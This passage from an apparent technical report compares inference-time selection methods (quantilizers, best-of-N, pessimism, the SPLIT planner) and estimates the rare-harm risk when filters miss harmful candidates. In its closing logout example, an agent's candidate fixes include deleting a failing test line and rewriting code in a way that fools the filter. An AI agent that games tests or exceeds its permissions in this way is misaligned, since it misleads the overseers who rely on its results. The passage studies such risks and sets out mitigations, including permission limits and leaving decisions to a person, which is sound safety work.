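| GSM8K | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −5.6% | −0.7% | +16.2% | +21.1% |
| MATH | +3.3% | +3.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Pessimism did better in 8 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, but many of the differences could be due to chance. Its clearest advantage was on GSM8K with the small reward model, where best-of-N did worse than no selection. All the answers were either right or wrong, so the results measure average quality, not severe harm.

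### The same limit on rare harm

These methods are easier to compare if they all have the same limit, so in the next table each makes the highest-ranked candidates five times as common as they are in the proposal distribution. The scores are ranks, spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the filter mistakenly ranks a harmful candidate among the highest, that candidate's risk is about five times its share of the proposal distribution, whichever method the system uses.

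| Method | Average rank of the output |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q at 20% | 90% |
| InferenceTimePessimism with β at 0.08 | 87% |
| Best-of-5 | 83% |
| Best-of-Poisson, five candidates on average | 81% |
| Soft best-of-N with λ at about 5, large pool | 81% |

Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson do slightly worse here than ordinary best-of-5 because they are designed to limit the KL divergence, which rare candidates barely affect. They are reasonable choices if the concern is average quality, but a developer who mainly fears a rare disaster would do better with a quantilizer. A quantilizer needs more compute, since picking at random from the top fifth works well only with a pool several times larger than five. A higher rank is also an advantage only if the proxy score still reflects true value near the top.

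### Planning from a small labelled test

The methods so far take the generator and the filter as given. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, also chooses which models to use, how many candidates to draw and how much to check them, within a fixed computing budget. It begins with a pilot, usually 32 candidates for each of a set of tasks, which records whether each candidate is correct and how the filter judged it. From these records it estimates how much difficulty varies between tasks, how often different models fail on the same tasks, and how much repeated checks share errors. It then calculates the expected success rate of every available combination and picks the one with the highest rate.

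Iyengar ran the pilot on half the tasks in each benchmark and tested the plan on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each approach fell short of the combination that proved best in hindsight.

| Tasks and filter | SPLIT | A simple rule | Shortfall of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated filter | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model | 12.35 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | Mix all the models equally | 2.33 |
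| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | Check each answer only once | 2.58 |
| Software issues, model judging patches | 0.33 | Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 2.62 |

The strongest model did badly on MATH because small budgets were too small for it to produce even one answer. With a budget equal to four answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, SPLIT drew three answers from that model, used the rest of the budget for checking and solved 36% of the problems. The table shows the best version of SPLIT for each row. A simpler version, which assumed that the patch judge was equally accurate on every issue, fell 2.36 points short on the software issues and did hardly better than the fixed threshold.

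SPLIT can choose a good combination even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the combinations. On CodeContests, its largest forecasting error averaged 3 to 8 points, depending on the budget, but most of that error was the same for every combination, so it didn't affect the ranking.

In another test, the system stopped working on each task once a candidate passed and used the compute this saved on tasks that had no passing candidate yet. This raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points. It may not make the system safer, though, because answers that pass late are wrong more often, and the test didn't penalize wrong answers more than missing ones. A developer worried about harm might prefer to leave the saved compute unused.

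### Rare harm in a pilot

In principle, a planner could also choose the diversity by subtracting L times the residual risk from the success rate, but a pilot contains too few harmful candidates to estimate that risk. The CodeContests pilot had 70 tasks with 32 candidates each, or 2,240 per model. If 0.1% of candidates were harmful, a pilot of 2,240 would contain about two harmful ones on average, and 11% of such pilots would contain none. Two are too few to tell whether the filter misses 5% or 20% of harmful candidates, and in the first example that difference moved the break-even loss from 42 successes to 10. At the 0.1% rate, collecting 50 harmful candidates would take about 50,000 draws.

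Ranking the combinations doesn't solve this problem either. A forecasting error cancels out only if it affects every combination equally, but a danger that appears only after widening affects only the wide ones. If the pilot doesn't reveal this danger, the planner will overrate the wide combinations.

Measuring the benefit takes far fewer tasks than measuring the harm. With success rates near 70%, about 4,000 tasks per setting are enough to estimate a two-point gain with a standard error of one point. But if one harmful output does as much harm as 1,000 successes do good, that gain justifies an added risk of only 0.002%, and by the rule of three, showing that the risk is that low would take 150,000 tasks with no harmful output. A pilot can estimate the gain and rule out large risks, but the developer needs other evidence about the rare ones, or a limit that doesn't depend on such evidence.

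### Five ways to reduce the risk

Suppose the developer has already widened the distribution, and the system has a harm share of 1%, a miss rate of 20% and a filter that passes 95% of good candidates. The table uses illustrative values to show what different changes could achieve.

| Change | Chance that an output does harm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 470 | |
| Fewer candidates | 1 in 470 | More tasks without an answer |
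| Narrower distribution (0.1% harmful, 5% missed) | 1 in 19,000 | The added successes |
| Stricter threshold (5% missed, 60% of good ones pass) | 1 in 1,200 | 1.6 times as many attempts |
| Similar second filter, independent errors | 1 in 2,200 | More checking, some good candidates blocked |
| Second filter that misses half of what the first missed | 1 in 890 | The same |
| Permissions that prevent nine-tenths of the harm | 1 in 4,700 | Tasks that need a forbidden action |

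On a given task, drawing fewer candidates can make the output safer with best-of-N but not with an accept-or-reject filter. Drawing 16 candidates instead of 64 cuts the risk from top-scoring harmful candidates to about a quarter. But in the earlier example with the narrow distribution, it also cut the chance of an excellent output from 47% to 15%.

Narrowing the distribution is the most effective change in the table because it removes harmful candidates and leaves ones the filter recognizes better. It is the obvious choice when widening brought little gain. It can fail if the generator's most likely answer is harmful, as with the models that wrote insecure code by default.

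If the filter scores a harmful candidate as perfectly safe, no threshold will block it. A second filter can catch such candidates if it uses different information. For example, a test of the old session token could supplement a model that reads the code. Another model of the same kind is more likely to repeat the first model's errors, as in the row with overlapping errors.

A developer can restrict what the agent is permitted to do without narrowing the range of candidates it generates. In the logout example, the developer could let the agent read the whole project and propose anything, but give it permission to change only the test files. The agent could still apply fix A, which makes the test wait for the logout, but it couldn't apply fix D, which rewrites the logout code, however convincing that fix looked to the filter. The restriction doesn't stop fix C, which deletes the failing line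 from the test, and it would block the correct fix if the fault were in the logout code. In that case, the agent could still describe the change and leave a person to decide whether to make it.
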